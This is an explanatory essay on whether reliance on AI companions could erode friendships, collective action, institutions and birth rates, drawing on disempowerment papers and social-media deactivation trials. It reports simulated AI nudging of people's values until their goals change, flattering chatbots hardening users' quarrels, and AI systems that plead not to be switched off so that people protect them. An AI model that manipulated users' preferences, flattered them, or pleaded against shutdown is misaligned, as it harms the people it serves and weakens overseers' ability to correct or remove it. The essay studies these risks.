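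In the simulations, an AI that slightly adjusted how much a person valued each option could eventually leave them considering only one. It could change the person's goals drastically even when its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than others. The simulations let small nudges build up, but real people may recover between nudges, as most participants in the persuasion experiments did within months.

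Mitelut and his co-authors raise an objection to their own argument. The needs for food, sleep and perhaps sex and company are biological, so an AI may be unable to talk people out of them. They partly agree, but reply that people can satisfy a need very poorly. According to one theory of motivation, people have innate needs to choose their own actions, to belong and to be good at something. An enslaved person could feel that all three needs were met by choosing among the few options left, befriending other enslaved people and taking pride in the work. Similarly, an AI might reduce relationships to some "minimum acceptable" level that still met the need for company, while people lost control over their lives without feeling the loss. Mitelut and his co-authors call this the "domestication" of humans.

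For dependence to weaken social organisation, AI would have to meet people's need for company well enough that they stopped looking elsewhere. People whom Zhao and colleagues paid to give up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely and saw more of other people, which is some evidence that today's assistants do not meet that need. But most participants had used AI mainly to get things done, and a more absorbing companion might meet the need better. The argument also depends on AI having much more power over people's surroundings than a chatbot has.

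### Handing over skills and decisions

Enfeeblement can happen without any change in what people want. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a version in which people hand tasks to AI because it is convenient. They then have less reason to learn how things work, so when a harder problem comes along, the only practical solution is to hand over more. Competition pushes companies the same way, since a firm that kept its human staff would lose to a cheaper rival. The paper compares the result to the film *WALL-E*, in which people depend on machines for everything.

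The experiments on skill loss support the first step of this argument, but they tested skills like working with fractions and performing bowel examinations. Organising people takes other skills, such as chairing a meeting or calming a dispute between neighbours. Some users had Claude write messages to their partners and relatives and sent them word for word, so people have begun to hand over some of this work too. The logs don't show whether those users became worse at writing their own messages.

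Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI relationships can be so satisfying in the short term that people withdraw from each other and lose social skills. This weakens the bonds they need to make collective decisions and help each other in a crisis. In a flood, for example, someone who knows the neighbours can say which of them can't manage the stairs. They offer no data for this claim. It is plausible, but AI might also help people cooperate, for example if a street used a chatbot to organise its flood defences.

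Hendrycks and his co-authors give desire a role in what they call "survival of the most addictive", in which platforms that refuse to use addictive designs lose influence to those that use them. They also expect people to protect AI systems that are charming or that plead not to be switched off, which would make it harder for society to get rid of a harmful one. The campaign to save GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored for a time, is a small example of such protection.

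### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people reasonably well largely because these institutions depend on people. A state that needs taxes, soldiers and educated workers has a reason to build schools and share power. Firms need customers, and most customers have money because they work. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending is about 70%.

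If AI did nearly all the work, governments' dependence on their citizens would fade. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Citizens would also have less power to make it care, because a strike achieves little when machines can replace the strikers. Elections would still exist, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that formal rights would last long without economic power behind them.

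People could lose their influence over governments in this way even if AI didn't manipulate their desires or make them emotionally dependent, and even if they had plenty of friends.

Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI companions to change culture by taking over some of the roles of friends, partners and therapists, because few people have easy access to unlimited affection and patience, and AI can supply both cheaply. They don't think this is obviously bad in itself, but they worry that AI may change culture too quickly for societies to develop "cultural antibodies", such as the wariness that people eventually learned towards spam. They also note that communities with ruinous customs have usually declined, and their customs have declined with them. If AI systems did most of the spreading, a ruinous custom could survive even as the people who followed it did badly.

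Automation also affects how a society would respond to dependence. While employers and governments need workers, they would have a reason to discourage a habit that kept many people at home, because it would cost them money. In a heavily automated economy, the same habit would cost them little, and they might even welcome it as a cheap way to keep people occupied. Dependence would then reduce output less, but it could weaken people's ability to organise more, because nobody powerful would gain from stopping it.

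### Private comfort and public life

Suppose a factory closes and lays off 200 people. They might meet in a pub, discover that they are all angry, and march to the town hall. If each of them instead spends the evening talking to a chatbot, they may all go to bed calmer and never march.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a paper from Google, that public grief, solidarity and outrage have helped to hold communities together and push them to act. If people take these feelings to a personal AI, the feelings become private and the pressure for action weakens. They also worry that people who get used to one-sided relationships will become less willing to give and take with others.

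Chatbots could weaken collective action without manipulating anyone. A chatbot that comforted workers honestly and effectively might reduce the pressure to act more than a bad one would. Each worker would be right to think the conversation had helped, and the loss would be visible only in what the workers failed to do as a group.

Denton and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not measure it. They also suggest that AI systems that stir up strong emotions to keep people engaged could make public life more polarised and volatile. Chatbots might calm some people and anger others, but a theory that allows for both outcomes is hard to test unless it specifies who will react in which way. The flattery experiments give some reason to expect anger, because people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering chatbot became surer they were right and less willing to make peace. After a factory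 closure, researchers could ask workers whether they talked about it with a chatbot or with other people, and whether they joined a protest, though workers who avoid protests may already be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

### How small withdrawals add up

Dependence on AI companions could weaken a society only if it reached many people, lasted, and replaced human ties instead of adding to them. Users, families, competing companies and governments would also have to fail to correct it.

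Daily use of AI for company is still uncommon, at about 4% of British adults. But a friendship needs two people, so the losses could spread beyond the users. Suppose that these 4% all dropped their friends, and that they had as many friends as everyone else and were scattered evenly through the population. The share of friendships lost would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.04)^2 \approx 7.8\%,$$

and nearly all of these would be with people who did not use AI for company every day. This is an extreme case. Most daily users probably keep their friends, and those who withdraw may have had few to begin with.

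Groups can be more fragile than friendships. For example, a weekly five-a-side football match might have 11 regular players and need at least 10 to turn up. If each player comes 95% of the time, independently of the others, the match goes ahead in about 90% of weeks. If each comes 90% of the time, it goes ahead in only about 70%. Each player has to miss just one more match in 20 for this to happen, and none of them has to be dependent on anything.

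However, the organiser can solve the problem by recruiting two more players. With 13 people who each come 90% of the time, the match goes ahead in about 97% of weeks. A small average effect on individuals could therefore do considerable damage to groups that can't adapt, but almost none to groups that can. The trials described earlier measured only individuals, so we can't use them to work out which kind of group is more common.

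### Experiments that paid people to leave social media

The closest measured comparison is social media, which researchers have paid large numbers of people to stop using. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who did spent more time with family and friends, and also more time watching television alone. Their wellbeing improved, and they became less politically polarised but knew less about the news. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

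In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues report a much bigger version of the experiment, which they ran with Meta before the 2020 presidential election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off it for one.

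| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in happiness, depression and anxiety combined | 0.060 standard deviations | 0.041 standard deviations |
| Where the freed time went | Mostly to other phone apps | Entirely to other phone apps |
| Groups with apparently larger effects | People over 35 | Women aged 18 to 24 |

These effects are small. The Facebook effect would put the average person who left ahead of about 52% of those who stayed. It is less than a quarter of the effect of a typical psychological intervention, which the researchers put at 0.27 standard deviations. The Instagram result is less certain because it lost statistical significance when the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested.

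The two experiments differ on whether people socialise more after leaving social media. In 2018, those who left Facebook did, but the 2020 experiment tracked phone use and found little sign of a shift to offline life, particularly for Instagram. This may be because the later experiment took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, when people had fewer chances to meet. It also relied on app data, which are more accurate than people's memories but don't record what people do off their phones.

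The trial in which Zhao and colleagues removed AI assistants looks more like the 2018 experiment. People who gave up AI reported 0.15 standard deviations more social interactions each day. The evidence that they spent more time socialising is weaker. The average increase of 0.13 standard deviations was not statistically significant, although the gap between the groups grew significantly over the two weeks. Two weeks after the trial, the people who had gone without AI for longer felt 0.18 standard deviations more competent and 0.18 more in control of their lives. This fits the argument about enfeeblement, but the finding needs to be replicated because neither difference had appeared at the end of the trial.

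The AI trial found no effect on emotional state, but with only 625 participants it would usually have missed an effect as small as 0.06 standard deviations. The result therefore doesn't show that AI is less harmful than Facebook.

All of these experiments removed a product from scattered individuals while their friends kept using it. If a whole town gave up Facebook or ChatGPT at once, people's friends would have more free time too, and socialising might increase much more. Or people who relied on Facebook to arrange their social lives might see less of each other. Allcott and Gentzkow's team acknowledge that the effects could differ if many people left together. CSMaP's *Testing the casual impact of social media reduction around the globe*, a project page from a research centre at New York University, describes plans to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut their social media use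 for two weeks, with data collection continuing through 2026. This larger trial will add evidence from other cultures, but it won't show what happens when a whole community cuts back together if its participants are also scattered individuals.

### Whether people would correct course

People can be unhappy with a product and still be unable to give it up alone. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026), Sunstein argues that many people use social media because other people do. Many of them wish the platform they use did not exist, and some would pay to get rid of it. But a student stays because she would lose touch with her classmates if she left on her own.

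Companions are less of a trap in this respect. A companion works just as well if nobody else has one, so a user who quits doesn't miss any invitations. But if most of a man's friends spent their evenings with companions, he could give up his own and still find nobody to go out with.

The experiments also suggest that a break can weaken a habit. People used Facebook less after four weeks away from it. The evidence for AI assistants is less clear, and the most dependent users would be the least likely to sign up for such an experiment.

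Families may find it harder to notice dependence on an AI companion than on drink or gambling, since a companion costs little and the conversations are private. Competition between companies discourages companions from making users feel guilty, which users resent, but not from flattering them, which they enjoy. Governments have started to act, but the strictest American rules protect only children. It is too early to say whether families, competition and regulation will be enough, but anyone who predicts social decline has to assume that all three will fail for a long time.

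### Marriage and births

If AI companions satisfied people's desire for a partner, fewer people might marry and have children, which would affect a society for generations. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, cite reports that Replika had more than ten million registered users by 2023, and that about 40% called their AI a romantic partner or spouse. Registered users include people who tried the app once and left, so these figures don't show how many such relationships are current.

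Researchers interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with an AI. They concluded that the AI tends to intensify the emotional state a person is already in, so some people benefit and others get worse. These interviews can't show whether the participants would otherwise have found a human partner. Some people may turn to an AI because they have given up on dating, and married people may also have an AI partner.

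We can't settle the matter from national statistics either, because birth rates in many countries began falling long before chatbots became popular. South Korea's fertility rate fell below one child per woman in 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and rose slightly in 2024, while chatbot use was growing. Neither change is strong evidence about the effect of companions, since housing costs, working hours and many other things affect whether people have children. Couples also tend to meet years before their first child is born, so companions that became popular in 2023 could hardly have affected births much by 2026.

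Too few people use AI companions at present for them to have a large effect on births. Fewer than 2% of British adults used a purpose-built companion in the past year. If all of them had half as many children as they otherwise would, births would fall by less than 1%. The effect could be much larger if AI partners became common among people in their twenties. Researchers could look for an effect by asking former Replika users whether they started dating in the year after the app removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, and comparing them with users of an app that had not changed.

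### Practice, support and earlier alarms

AI companions might also strengthen human ties. Denton and colleagues accept that rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI can make people more confident when they have it with a person. They think this may matter most to people who are anxious, or who live where seeking mental health care carries a stigma. For example, a shy man might use a chatbot to practise asking a colleague to lunch, then ask her and make a friend.

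It is less clear how often this happens. If practice were a common benefit, giving people a companion should improve their social lives, but the three-week trial described earlier found no overall change. The people with the least support may also gain the least. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that companions improve the wellbeing of people who already have a moderate number of friends, while in the Stanford survey of Character.AI users, heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing among people with few friends. Even so, some people currently have nobody to talk to except a chatbot.

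Dependence on AI has even created some new social organisation. Members of the community that Pang and colleagues studied swap advice on how to write instructions for their AI partners, celebrate milestones together and help each other when an update changes a partner's personality. People also organised to save GPT-4o, and partly succeeded. These groups depend on companies that could change their products at any time, but so do many other online communities.

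Earlier technologies raised similar worries. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam argued that Americans had been withdrawing from clubs, churches and public meetings for decades, and estimated that television and other electronic entertainment explained perhaps a quarter of the decline. More recently, critics have blamed video games for keeping young men out of work, though the evidence is mixed. American society did not collapse in either case, which is some reason to doubt predictions that AI will cause a collapse. But if Putnam was right, television still did a good deal of slow damage, which is easy to miss.

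The economist Benjamin Olken tested Putnam's idea in Indonesia, where mountains block television signals to some villages and not others. His 2009 paper reported that people in villages with better reception took part in fewer social activities and trusted each other less. But their villages were governed no worse, judging by what happened at village meetings and how much money went missing from a road project. People can apparently see less of each other and still run a village as well as before, at least for a while. An AI companion, unlike television, responds to its user and can take the place of a particular person, so it might damage close relationships more than public meetings. Researchers could look for both kinds of damage by measuring attendance and trust, as Olken did, in places where companions become popular at different times.
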